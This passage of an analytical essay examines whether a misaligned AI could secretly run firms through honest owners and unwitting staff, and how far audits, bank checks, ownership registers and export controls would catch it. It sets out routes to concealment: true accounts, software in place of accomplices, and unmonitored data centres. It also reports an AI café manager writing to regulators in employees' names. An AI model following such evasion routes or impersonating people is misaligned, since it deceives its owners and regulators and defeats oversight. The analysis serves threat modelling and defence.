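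Some work also requires training. A stranger can hand over a parcel after reading two sentences, but has to be taught to run a machine or keep a laboratory clean, and an employer recovers the cost of teaching only if the person comes back. A worker who returns every week begins to recognise the addresses and the other workers, as an employee would. Errands may be enough if an AI's plan needs only a few simple physical acts, but an AI that needs a factory or a warehouse has to keep its staff, so it faces the problems that Andon Market had.

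### With no human behind it

Andon Labs supplied most of what Luna needed to operate in the ordinary economy. The company signed the lease and provided the money and the card. It legally employs all the shop's staff, guarantees their pay, and has stated that no one's livelihood depends "on an AI's judgment alone". It also reviewed the dismissal. Andon Labs signed the lease in Stockholm too, and Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that humans provided the café's starting capital.

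Luna's own account describes less human involvement. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, stock and schedules, mostly without human input. Luna refers problems such as broken tools and strategic uncertainty to "the Board", its name for the people at Andon Labs. The Next Web, however, concludes that every consequential decision so far has followed a human prompt. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since routine decisions such as ordering greeting cards are not consequential. But an AI's description of its own independence is poor evidence, and the dismissal supports The Next Web's conclusion.

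Mona went further in dealing with the authorities. *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026) reports that it handled the café's permits as well as its suppliers and recruitment. According to PYMNTS, it also wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees. It did this within weeks, though it had no hidden plan. In a front company this would be a serious risk, because officials might reply to the named employee, who would know he had not written the letter. Fortune reports that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection, but an inspection of working conditions would not normally uncover what a firm is for.

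If the AI needs human backers, the risk of exposure again grows with the number of accomplices. Suppose an AI employed about 1,000 people in 333 shops with three staff each. If every shop needed one backer who knew the plan, and each backer had a 2% chance of exposing it in a year, the plan would have about a 0.1% chance of lasting the year. With one backer for every ten shops, the chance would be 51%, and with one for every hundred it would be about 94%. The number of shops one person can look after therefore matters more than whether the AI needs any human help. Andon Market suggests that this number is small, because a whole company was watching one shop and still took months to deal with the lateness. The number should rise as agents improve.

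But the backers would not have to be accomplices. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform on which people can hand an entire business to AI agents with access to email, phone, banking and a browser. It is a research preview with a waiting list. Petersson expects that AI will run some companies completely and employ people. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his company has also published its failures, which makes its experiments more credible than an advertisement. If such services become common, many honest owners will provide the lease, the bank account and the employment contracts for a firm they don't manage. An AI with goals of its own would then start with what Andon Labs gave Luna, and nobody involved would need to know about those goals.

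No experiment has yet shown an AI running a firm with human staff and no human behind it, and lawyers disagree about whether a company can lawfully exist without a human in control. For now, a misaligned AI is more likely to run a firm for an honest owner, but that owner is also a safeguard. He can read the accounts, ask why the firm bought something and cancel the AI's access. Because his own money is at stake, he has more reason to check than most employees do.

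## What audits, banks and company registers detect

An honest owner who puts an AI in charge of a business can check on it but may not know what to look for. Outsiders also check firms, whoever runs them. Accountants examine the books, banks ask who their customers are and watch the payments, and some governments keep a register of who owns each company. Whether any of them would recognise a misaligned AI's purpose depends on what they are looking for.

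### Financial audits

In a financial audit, an outside accountant compares a firm's accounts with evidence such as contracts, invoices, letters from banks and counts of stock, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole are free of errors large enough to mislead a reader. This opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. Auditors test samples instead of checking every payment, and their professional standards state that even a careful audit may miss a fraud if people forge documents or collude.

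An auditor has to learn how a firm makes its money before he can judge its accounts. International standards also require him to consider the business reason for any significant transaction that looks unusual. But he is looking for signs that somebody is misstating the results or stealing from the firm. If a parcel company buys a second warehouse, he checks that the warehouse exists, that the company owns it and that the accounts show the right price. If the company says it expects more parcels, and its sales make that plausible, he has little reason to ask what else the warehouse might be used for.

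Not every company needs an audit. Companies whose shares trade on American stock exchanges have to publish audited accounts every year, but American law has no general requirement for private companies to do so. EU law requires audits of large and medium-sized companies and of "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Each member state decides whether to require them of small companies. According to the British government's guidance, *Audit exemption for private limited companies*, a private company may be exempt for financial years that begin on or after 6 April 2025 if it meets at least two of three conditions: a turnover of no more than £15 million, assets of no more than £7.5 million, and no more than 50 employees on average. Its shareholders can still ask for an audit.

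A British company with 1,000 full-time staff would therefore need an audit. It has too many employees to meet the headcount condition for exemption, and it could meet the turnover condition only if it took in £15,000 or less per employee, which would not cover a full-time minimum wage. A private American company of the same size might have no legal duty to hire an auditor, but it would probably hire one anyway if it wanted to borrow heavily.

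Audits have a modest record even at detecting false accounts, which they are meant to find. Dyck, Morse and Zingales credited auditors with exposing 10% of the corporate frauds they studied. This figure understates what audits achieve because it leaves out frauds deterred by the prospect of an audit. But it suggests that a firm can deceive its auditor for some time.

### What the auditors missed at Wirecard

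The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, for about a decade. Wirecard had more than 5,000 employees and in 2018 joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the accounts for 2019 because it could not confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's total assets, that Wirecard said it held in accounts in the Philippines. The two banks named in the paperwork said that Wirecard was not their customer and that the documents were false. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and within days it filed for insolvency.

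One of the simplest things an audit should establish is whether a company has the cash it reports. In earlier audits of Wirecard, EY had relied on confirmations from a trustee who supposedly looked after the company's accounts. The fraud was exposed after EY insisted on confirmation from the banks themselves. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest entities for two years.

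Well before this, a former Wirecard lawyer in Singapore had passed internal documents to the *Financial Times*, which reported in early 2019 that the company was suspected of falsifying its accounts. Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against the journalists. The outsiders who could have acted on the lawyer's evidence distrusted the journalists who published it, so the fraud continued for more than a year after an insider had correctly reported it.

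The Wirecard case suggests that a large company with thousands of staff, most of them doing ordinary work, can get past its auditors for years. But Wirecard reported money it did not have, so it could have been ruined at any time by a bank truthfully answering a letter about its balance. A misaligned AI's company might not have this weakness, because if it really earned its money, the bank's answer would match its accounts.

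### What banks look for

Customer due diligence is the set of checks a bank makes on who a customer is, who owns it and what its money is for. A company that wants an account has to identify its beneficial owners and describe its business, so that the bank knows roughly what payments to expect. The bank then monitors the account for transactions that don't fit. If it suspects a crime, it sends the authorities a suspicious activity report, which it must keep secret from the customer.

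Banks in the United States now repeat the ownership check less often. FinCEN, the Treasury office responsible for financial crime, previously required them to identify a company's owners each time the company opened a new account. An order that took effect on 13 February 2026, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, requires this only when the company first becomes a customer, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on what the company told it, and when the bank's own risk assessment calls for it. Banks must still monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. FinCEN argues that the change removes duplicated work without weakening the safeguards. That seems reasonable for a company whose owners stay the same, but the bank now depends more on noticing when they change.

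A new EU regulation will introduce common rules for all member states from July 2027, and AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, has been working out the details. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) specify what information a bank must collect for standard checks, for simplified checks on low-risk customers and for enhanced checks on risky ones. On 2 December 2026, AMLA published guidelines for the period after a customer has opened an account. These apply to notaries, lawyers and company service providers as well as banks, according to *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026).

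These rules are more promising than an audit because they all require somebody to ask about purpose, but the question is narrow. A bank asks why a customer wants an account so that it can compare the answer with the payments. A parcel company matches its description if it receives money from people who send parcels and spends it on drivers, fuel and rent. The bank has to consider whether money came from a crime, so a large sum from a company with no connection to parcels would give it grounds for suspicion, but it has no comparable reason to ask what is in the vans.

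### Why most alerts are false

Even a good screen for deceptive firms would mostly flag honest ones, because deceptive firms are rare. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect is. Suppose there are 1,000,000 firms, of which 100 are deceptive. A screen catches 80% of the deceptive firms and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then raises 80 correct alerts and 49,995 false ones, so the share of alerts that are right is

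80 / (80 + 49,995) = 0.16%

or about one in 626. The screen is informative, since a flagged firm is about 16 times as likely to be deceptive as a firm picked at random. But an investigator who opened a file on a flagged firm would still almost always find an honest business. If each file took two hours, the alerts would need a year's work from about 56 people, and 20 deceptive firms would not be among them.

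A bank can run a second screen on the firms the first one flagged, and then a third. The table assumes that the screens have the same error rates and make independent errors. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Number of screens a firm must trigger | Deceptive firms flagged (of 100) | Honest firms flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 64 | about 2,500 | 2.5% |
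| 3 | 51 | about 125 | 29% |

Three screens leave a list short enough for people to investigate properly, but they miss nearly half of the deceptive firms. In practice the screens' mistakes would probably not be independent, because every screen that used the same data would be likely to flag an honest company with unusual payments. A second screen helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as a visit or a complaint from a supplier.

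AI could make the workload much easier to manage. Software that read 50,000 files overnight would cost far less than 56 investigators, and it might also lower the 5% false-alarm rate. For half of the alerts to be correct, a single screen that still caught 80 deceptive firms could flag no more than about one honest firm in 12,500.

Reading files faster does not help if nothing in them distinguishes deceptive firms from honest ones. Suppose the 100 deceptive firms pay their taxes, earn their own money and name their real owners. The screen might then flag 5% of them, the same rate as for honest firms. It would catch five, and about one alert in 10,000 would be correct, which is no better than choosing firms at random.

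### Who owns the company

When a bank's alert or an employee's tip leads investigators to a company, one of the first things they want to know is who is behind it. LoPucki warned in 2018 that American governments could not answer this question. That began to change in 2021, when Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to tell FinCEN who owned them. The rule implementing the act covered about 32 million companies.

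The government has since abandoned the scheme for nearly all of them. An interim rule exempted American companies in March 2025, and FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a final rule on 11 August 2026. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they need not name owners who are US persons. FinCEN estimates that about 28,000 companies must still report, so more than 99.9% of those originally covered are exempt (Randall 2026, *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*). FinCEN also plans to delete the information that American companies and owners have already supplied, which Randall expects to happen by February 2027. It had received about 15 million reports before the interim rule.

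Oregon and 20 other states sued on 27 October 2026 to stop this. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) says the Act helps police and prosecutors catch money launderers. According to Randall's summary of the complaint, the states argue that an agency cannot repeal an act of Congress by exempting almost everyone from it, and that deleting the reports would break a requirement to keep each one for at least five years after the company ends. FinCEN relies on a power in the Act to exempt companies whose reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to law enforcement. The case is at an early stage, so the database may survive.

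American banks must still ask companies who owns them. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz point out in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that the final rule leaves this duty in place, although FinCEN has acknowledged that the law obliges it to revise the banks' rule too. For now, if an American company has a bank account, the bank has usually recorded who owns the company, but an investigator has to find out which bank holds the record.

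EU countries do keep central registers, but they dispute who may read them. A 2018 directive opened them to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck this down because it let a potentially unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that at least eight countries suspended public access immediately. The ruling mostly affected journalists and campaigners, who had been using the registers well, because police, financial intelligence units and banks did not depend on the public's right of access. In 2018, for example, Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's open register to find that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company.

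Under the rules that replaced public access, a person must show a legitimate interest. Journalists, academics and civil society groups that work on money laundering qualify automatically, as do people who may do business with the company. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the detailed rules into law, and on 25 September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 that had not reported doing so. Near the end of the two-month reply period, Austria had new rules in force and Greece had passed a law, but *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found no new steps by eleven of the 18. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) keeps to the court's earlier view of privacy and bars a country from putting shareholders' personal data online without any condition on who may see it.

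Britain has gone furthest in checking that the people on its company register are real. Since 18 November 2025, Companies House, the agency that runs the public register, has required directors and "people with significant control" to verify their identities. A new company cannot register until its directors have done so. After a year, about 90% of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and uncovered 14,000 inaccurate addresses. These errors suggest how unreliable the register was before, and finding them is good evidence that verification improves it.

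Identity verification makes it harder to run a company behind an invented person, but it doesn't test what a real person knows. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that someone can have significant control without formal ownership, for instance by influencing key decisions. An AI that chose a company's suppliers, staff and investments would fit that description, except that it is not a person. An honest owner who had let it run his business would still verify his identity and appear on the register as the rightful owner. The register would show his name, but not that somebody or something else was making the decisions.

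### Companies with no human in control

A company with no human in control would have nobody to name in the register. Bayern thinks American law allows such a company. Scherer disagrees, arguing that even if the wording of the statutes seems to permit a company without human members, it would violate their intent and structure, and judges would stop it as they stop other abuses of technicalities.

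Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answers that company law has a long history of accepting forms that once seemed absurd. Single-owner companies are now ordinary, but lawyers once considered them a loophole. He adds that only one state needs to accept his reading, because other states generally accept a company's internal arrangements if its home state does. Even if every court agreed with Scherer, he thinks less controversial arrangements would have much the same practical effect and be very hard for courts to police.

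Bayern's practical point is stronger than his legal one. Nobody can be sure how a judge would treat a company without members, and Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* cites a Delaware statute that requires the directors of a corporation (a different kind of company) to be human. But an AI does not need a company without members if one with human members can leave every decision to it. Bayern also concedes that the company he describes would still be subject to outside regulation, that a state could try to dissolve it, and that it would need a lawyer whenever somebody sued it.

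A company with no human in charge would also have trouble opening a bank account. American banks have to record a human with significant responsibility for managing each company that opens an account, so a company with nobody to name would fail at that point, even if the courts accepted its founding documents. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. Under these rules, a criminal scheme that might otherwise involve no humans would need at least one. That person may be an accomplice, wilfully blind, or an honest owner who trusts the software.

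In a 2026 article, Arbel and colleagues propose extending such rules from companies to AIs. They begin with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant works with copies of itself and with other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI tells him that his house has been using a defence contractor's network. The agents that took part have vanished or deny responsibility, and nobody can establish which AI did it. Arbel and colleagues call tying each AI action to a responsible human "thin" identification, and compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers.

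Their solution is the A-corp, a company run by AIs but owned by humans. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which its AIs would have to present to sign a contract, apply for a loan or dispose of property. If they did not present it, the law would treat the company as having done nothing. The law would also require identifiable human owners, so anyone who dealt with an A-corp could trace its actions to a person, who would be responsible for any harm they could reasonably have prevented. The article argues that the law should make this system compulsory because too few companies would adopt it by choice.

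Such a system would help with the responsibility gap that Krook describes, and it would give owners a reason to supervise their AIs. It would do less to reveal a hidden aim, because a misaligned AI with an honest owner could hold a valid certificate and present it for every transaction. Arbel and colleagues recognise that naming an owner is not enough, because AIs will sometimes do harm without telling any human. They hope the threat of losing a company's assets will deter such harm, but it would have little effect on an AI that needs the company only until a final act.

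### The North Korean IT workers

Hiring checks raise the same difficulty as ownership checks. For years North Korea has sent teams of trained programmers abroad, often to China or Russia, to get remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or false identities. Most of their pay goes to the government. Wired's *North Korea Stole Your Job* (2025) describes one American, Christina Chapman, who kept several dozen of these workers' company laptops in her Arizona house so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. Prosecutors said her operation involved at least 300 employers, including a large television network and a car manufacturer, and passed on at least $17 million.

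The usual roles are reversed here, since the companies were honest and the staff had the hidden purpose, but the case shows what ordinary controls detect when the work is real. One of the workers developed websites for a multinational company for nearly a year, and his manager thought he was the most productive member of the team. The company had paid his wages and received the work, so an auditor who checked the payroll would have found the amounts correct. Spread over 300 employers, $17 million is about $57,000 each, which is hardly noticeable in a car manufacturer's accounts.

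The false part was the identity, and even companies that checked it made mistakes. KnowBe4, which trains other companies in security, hired a man whose background check and identity document both cleared. Its security team caught him when somebody tried to install malicious software on his work computer. The multinational became suspicious when colleagues held a surprise birthday celebration on a video call and the worker told them it wasn't his birthday, apparently because he had forgotten the date in his records. Its security team then found remote-control software on his computer. In both cases, the worker's behavior alerted the company after he had passed its formal checks.

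The multinational dismissed the man and learned that he was a North Korean agent only when federal investigators found one of his pay stubs in Chapman's house. Employee tips in fraud cases are similar. A company that notices something odd usually ends the relationship to solve its own problem, and no one connects its experience with that of 299 others until an investigator has a reason to compare them.

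Chapman was the weak point of the scheme. According to Wired, a company messaged her in 2020 asking her to be its "US face" and help overseas workers find jobs. Michael Barnhart, an investigator who studies these schemes, says this is the standard pattern, in which an innocuous first contact is followed by larger and larger requests. By 2023 she was telling her contacts that she could go to federal prison for falsifying documents. In February 2025 she pleaded guilty to charges connected with money laundering, wire fraud and identity theft. She may have been unwitting at the start, but she did not remain so, as one would expect of a helper who handles the false documents herself. Because she served hundreds of jobs, a single search exposed a large part of the operation.

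The organisers seem to have wanted helpers who knew less. *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company banned dozens of accounts whose behaviour matched the North Korean scheme, though it could not establish who was behind them. The users had ChatGPT write job applications, references and posts that apparently aimed to recruit US citizens who would not know what they were supporting. OpenAI saw only a small part of the activity and does not say whether anybody responded. The posts are evidence that criminals see value in unwitting helpers and already use AI to look for them, but they do not show that this recruitment works.

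North Korea has advantages that a misaligned AI would lack. The workers' relatives at home are effectively hostages, which makes the workers less likely to defect, and the state can protect the organisers from arrest. But an AI would not need anyone to sit in front of 300 laptops under a false name. If it ran its own company, the staff could use their real names, and an employment check would find nothing false about them.

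### A profitable firm with true accounts

Wirecard's accounts and the North Korean workers' identities were false, so somebody could in principle check them against the facts. Auditors, banks and registrars would find no such false statement from a firm that earns its own money, reports it accurately and names its real owner, even if the firm does not disclose its ultimate purpose.

Suppose the parcel company has 1,000 employees and makes a profit. Its honest owner has left the management to an AI, which wants the warehouses, vans and drivers for a plan of its own that it has not yet begun. The auditor confirms that the profit is real, the bank sees the payments it expected, and the register correctly names the owner. None of them has made a mistake, because the law doesn't require them to check the AI's intentions.

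However, that company has to be profitable, and Andon Market was not. If a misaligned AI's firm needed regular payments from elsewhere to cover its losses, a bank would want to know where they came from, and an auditor would ask whether the firm could survive without them. If the AI had stolen the money or raised it by fraud, it would be moving criminal proceeds into a supervised account, which banks look for. These controls therefore work best against an AI that manages badly, and they will probably lose some of their value as AI improves.

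Auditors and banks examine a company as a whole, so they are not necessarily more likely to notice something at a company with 1,000 employees than at one with 100. The chance of detection does rise if the AI divides its staff between companies, since each needs its own bank account. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank has a 5% chance per year of discovering what a company is really for. A single company then has a 95% chance of going unnoticed for a year. With 20 companies, if the discovery of one leads to the rest, the chance falls to 36%. Bank records also help investigators follow the money from one company to the next.

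These controls may contribute most once an investigation has begun. A bank record that looked ordinary for three years can still show whom a company paid, once an investigator has some other reason to check. The employer that issued the pay stub saw no significance in it until somebody found it in Chapman's house. Deleting a national ownership database therefore does harm by slowing later investigations, even if the database would seldom have raised an alarm by itself.

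Under some other controls, officials do consider what a thing is for. Governments require export licences for certain goods and permits for certain products, and an official may ask who will use them and how. These controls apply only to particular goods and activities, so they would affect a parcel company only if its plan required such a licence or permit.

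## Tasks that cannot be made to look lawful

The parcel company needed no special licence, so no official ever asked what its vans were for. A company whose plan involved restricted goods or open crime would face closer scrutiny. How far unwitting employees could carry such a plan depends on which of its tasks would look criminal to the people doing them.

### Four classes of task

The table sorts tasks by what makes them lawful. The short names in the first column are used from here on.

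| Class | Who sees the task | What that person has to believe | Does it need a knowing accomplice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: lawful whatever the purpose, such as renting an office | Landlords, suppliers and staff | That the company will pay | No |
| Licensed: lawful only with a licence, such as selling medicines | The same people, whoever signs the application, and an official | That the application is true | Only if the person who signs it knows it is false |
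| End-use: lawful only if the stated use is true, such as exporting a machine that could also make weapons parts | The seller, the carrier and sometimes customs officers | That the customer and the use are real | Not for the sale, but probably once the goods reach their real use |
| Openly unlawful, such as bribery or violence | Whoever does it, and usually the victim or the person taking the bribe | No belief would make it lawful | Yes, unless a machine does it |

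American courts have had to decide how much a seller can infer from what he sells. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a drug wholesaler in Buffalo had sold morphine by post to a Dr Tate, who practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets in a little over two years and supplied addicts and dealers with them. The Supreme Court upheld the wholesaler's conviction for conspiracy, even though the company had Tate's official order forms and none of its representatives had ever met him.

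Justice Rutledge, who wrote the opinion, contrasted the wholesaler with people who had sold sugar and cans to illegal distillers. The Court had cleared those sellers of conspiracy in an earlier case, although some of them probably knew what the distillers were doing. Sugar has so many honest uses that a large order is suspicious at most. Rutledge wrote that "Gangsters, not hunters or small boys, comprise the normal private market for machine guns", and a large order for a restricted drug can similarly be conclusive.

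A supplier of ordinary goods is therefore a poor source for investigators. He can infer little from the order, and even if he guesses the truth, he may have committed no crime and so have no reason to trade information for leniency. A supplier of restricted goods can infer more and has more to lose. But licensing doesn't guarantee that anyone acts quickly. The Bureau of Narcotics warned the wholesaler in 1936 that convicted doctors were buying from it, and Tate was still buying morphine there in 1940.

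Fewer tasks are openly unlawful than it seems, also because a task only has to look lawful to the person doing it. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a television show, and Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against them. The deception meant the plot needed two fewer knowing accomplices, but it still needed others, including whoever prepared the poison, and the police arrested both women within days.

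### A data centre, from the lease to the chips

A Malaysian company that builds and staffs a data centre in Malaysia is a harmless example that covers most of these classes. A data centre is a building full of computers that other firms rent. Leasing the land and hiring electricians, guards and technicians are ordinary tasks. An electrician might notice that the building will use an enormous amount of power, but this is normal for a data centre.

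The building needs permits. Officials check the plans, the fire exits and the grid connection, and they have to believe that the drawings are accurate. They have no reason to ask what the computers will calculate.

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that changed how export controls on the most advanced chips apply to data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it added a licence requirement for advanced computing items going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers would divert them. The rule excludes sales to qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States, but the exporter has to report them. From 19 November, when the rule took effect, the Malaysian company's chip purchases needed a licence,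 while those of an American competitor in Malaysia might still need none.

The rule also creates the task of checking how the chips will be used. An exporter needs a licence if the chips are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop the use of remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to such data centres. The seller has to rely on what the data centre tells him about its customers. That information could be true on the day of the sale but false a year later, and the data centre's own sales staff would be better placed than the seller to notice the change.

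An honest company would never carry out an openly unlawful task. Bribing an official for a licence would be one such task, and at least two people would then know about the crime.

These controls would do little to stop a misaligned AI that managed the data centre for an honest owner and used some of the chips for its own purposes. The new end-use test concerns where the customers are based, and the customer list could be accurate. Computing power is probably one of the things such an AI would most want, yet it would not need an accomplice at any step from the lease to the chips. A licence constrains a hidden plan only if the conditions for getting it relate to the plan. An explosives licence is a better safeguard because officials can ask where the explosives will be kept and inspectors can count them.

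### The Malaysian factory in Khan's network

Malaysia was also where factory staff apparently made parts for a nuclear weapons programme without knowing it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium, ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya ordered enough centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, to require about a million parts, according to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006). The network recruited workshops in several countries to make the parts, including Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, near Kuala Lumpur.

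SCOPE had about 30 permanent employees, who believed the parts were for the petroleum and gas industry, according to a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). Workers told journalists the same thing (Taipei Times, 2004). The order came from B.S.A. Tahir, a businessman in Dubai who was close to Khan. On Tahir's recommendation, SCOPE took on a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, who worked at the factory from April 2002. The police concluded that only Tahir and Tinner knew about the arrangements with Libya, and that SCOPE's managers thought the single order, worth about 13 million ringgit (roughly $3.4 million), was an ordinary contract.

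The American government disagreed about the managers. The Department of State's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009) lists 13 people and two companies that "knowingly aided or abetted" a country's attempt to get nuclear material. One of them is Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain, who ran SCOPE's parent company. The notice presents no evidence, so the finding is hard to assess. But the Malaysian police were not well placed to be impartial either. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the prime minister's son was the parent company's biggest shareholder, though the prime minister said he had told the police to investigate without fear or favour. Salisbury also writes in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks* (2018) that very few people fully knew what the parts were for, but he cites the police report, so this is not independent confirmation. Neither government accused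 the workers on the factory floor.

The staff saw some odd behaviour. Tinner always took back his drawings when a part was finished and said he was protecting trade secrets. Many employees told the police that he also erased drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk and his personnel file. According to the police, the staff accepted his explanation and suspected nothing.

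Specialists might not have done any better. The police showed photographs of the parts to experts at two Malaysian nuclear agencies, who found it difficult to confirm that the parts were from a centrifuge because other industries could use similar ones. The police concluded that a person had to know about the secret network to judge what the parts were for.

Intelligence agencies, however, had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and by early 2003 the American and British governments had enough evidence to act against his network. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, a summary of a talk by Albright, reports that the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian company and that this led to the seizure of the shipment. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* adds that spy satellites tracked the cargo. In early October 2003 the authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German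 ship bound for Libya, to the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers.

The parts were in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them, which tied the shipment to the factory. Staff who thought they were filling an ordinary order had no reason to leave the logo off. But Albright and Hinderstein note that the Americans and their allies failed to intercept many centrifuge parts from Turkey that were on the same ship.

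In 2009 Urs Tinner said on Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about the delivery. He was under investigation in Switzerland at the time, which gave him an obvious reason to say so. If he was telling the truth, the network lost its shipment because of one of the two people who, according to the police, knew where it was going.

The cover story therefore deceived the workers for well over a year, and perhaps the managers too, but it did not fool an agency that had an informant and already knew about the network. Malaysian law also made the cover story easier to sustain. The police found that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law, because none controlled these parts. Exporting them was an ordinary task in Malaysia, though it would have been a licensed or end-use task in a country with stricter controls. Albright and Hinderstein write that many of the network's suppliers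 were in places where officials were unlikely to look closely, and that the suppliers had little reason, from either conscience or fear of punishment, to check what they were told.

Governments responded by bringing more exports under control. In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, agreed that every member should adopt a "catch-all" rule. This lets a government block the export of an item that is on no control list but might be meant for a nuclear weapons programme. The same year, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to maintain effective export controls. Such rules turn many ordinary tasks into end-use tasks, but they work only if governments enforce them. Companies in Turkey and South Africa supplied Khan even though both countries already belonged to the group.

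### Why disguise weakens as a plan advances

SCOPE's staff only had to believe one cover story about one order. A plan that also used what it bought would be harder to disguise, partly because separate tasks are eventually combined.

Suppose that one company in 10,000 is deceptive, and that each odd fact is five times as likely to turn up at a deceptive company as at an honest one. Each fact then multiplies the odds of deception by five. Someone who knows one odd fact should put the probability of deception at about 1 in 2,000. With three facts it is 1.2%, and with six it is 61%. These numbers are illustrative, and the probability would rise more slowly if the facts had a common innocent explanation. Still, six employees could each reasonably ignore a fact that would alarm someone who knew all six. As a plan advances, goods from many suppliers have to reach the same place, and whoever uses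 them there can see what no supplier could. For example, the people who assembled the atomic bomb had to know about it, even though the women who worked at Oak Ridge did not.

The plan's effects also become visible. People have no particular reason to doubt a cover story while a company is only preparing, but once somebody is hurt or something valuable disappears, the story has to convince investigators who know a crime has taken place and are looking for whoever did it.

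Investigators then see the earlier work differently. If they start with a 10% probability that a company is involved, two of the odd facts in the example raise it to 74%. This is roughly what happened at SCOPE. Staff remembered Tinner's habit of collecting his drawings, which had looked like commercial caution, but after the seizure the police took it as a sign that he wanted to leave no trace. Unwitting employees have no crime of their own to hide, so a large workforce that was no threat to a plan for years can supply many willing witnesses.

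A plan may lose its disguise too late for anyone to stop it. Gold Apollo's founder told reporters about the odd bank payments only after the pagers had exploded. Losing disguise is therefore a bigger problem for a plan that has to keep operating after its first visible effects than for one that ends with a single attack.

### Plans that need few people for the unlawful part

A defender of the unlimited workforce could accept that some tasks are impossible to disguise but reply that a plan may need hardly any people to do them. Software can already commit some crimes. Krook describes a November 2025 case in which Anthropic found that Chinese hackers had used its model Claude to attack about thirty targets around the world. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, but models have improved a great deal since then, so the low success rate is a poor guide to what they could do now. Claude did most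 of the work, which Krook says would otherwise have taken an entire team of hackers. If that team had ten members, each with a 2% yearly chance of exposing the plan, the chance of exposure within a year would have been 18%. Replacing all ten with software would remove that risk.

People still directed those attacks, and Anthropic identified them. A misaligned AI acting on its own would have no human accomplices to inform on it, but its developer might still notice what it was doing. That check would also be missing if the AI ran on computers that no developer monitored, which is one reason a data centre managed by an AI would matter more than a parcel company.

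Robots could do the same for physical crimes. If a robot can load a van or force a door, the AI does not need a human accomplice who might go to the police. People still have to make, sell and repair the robot, and the manufacturer may keep a record of what it does, but they could all believe its work was lawful.

Some plans might also involve very little that is openly unlawful, like the one described earlier in which an AI does only lawful business for years and leaves any crime until the end.

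This reply is strong for theft or sabotage through computers, where software can do nearly everything, but much weaker for a plan to hold territory or control a population by force. Such a plan would need a large number of people to do openly violent things for a long time, or a comparable number of robots. The reply shows that some plans don't need people to do openly unlawful work, but not that people could do such work without knowing it was unlawful.

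### Which people the ceiling applies to

The criminal scale ceiling therefore still applies to the part of a plan that cannot be disguised. In the formula (1 − p)^k × (1 − q)^m, that part determines the minimum k, the number of people who know. These people include those who carry out the openly unlawful tasks and anyone who must know the truth to direct or supply them. The number of unwitting employees, m, is subject only to a looser limit, which depends on what they might notice and report.

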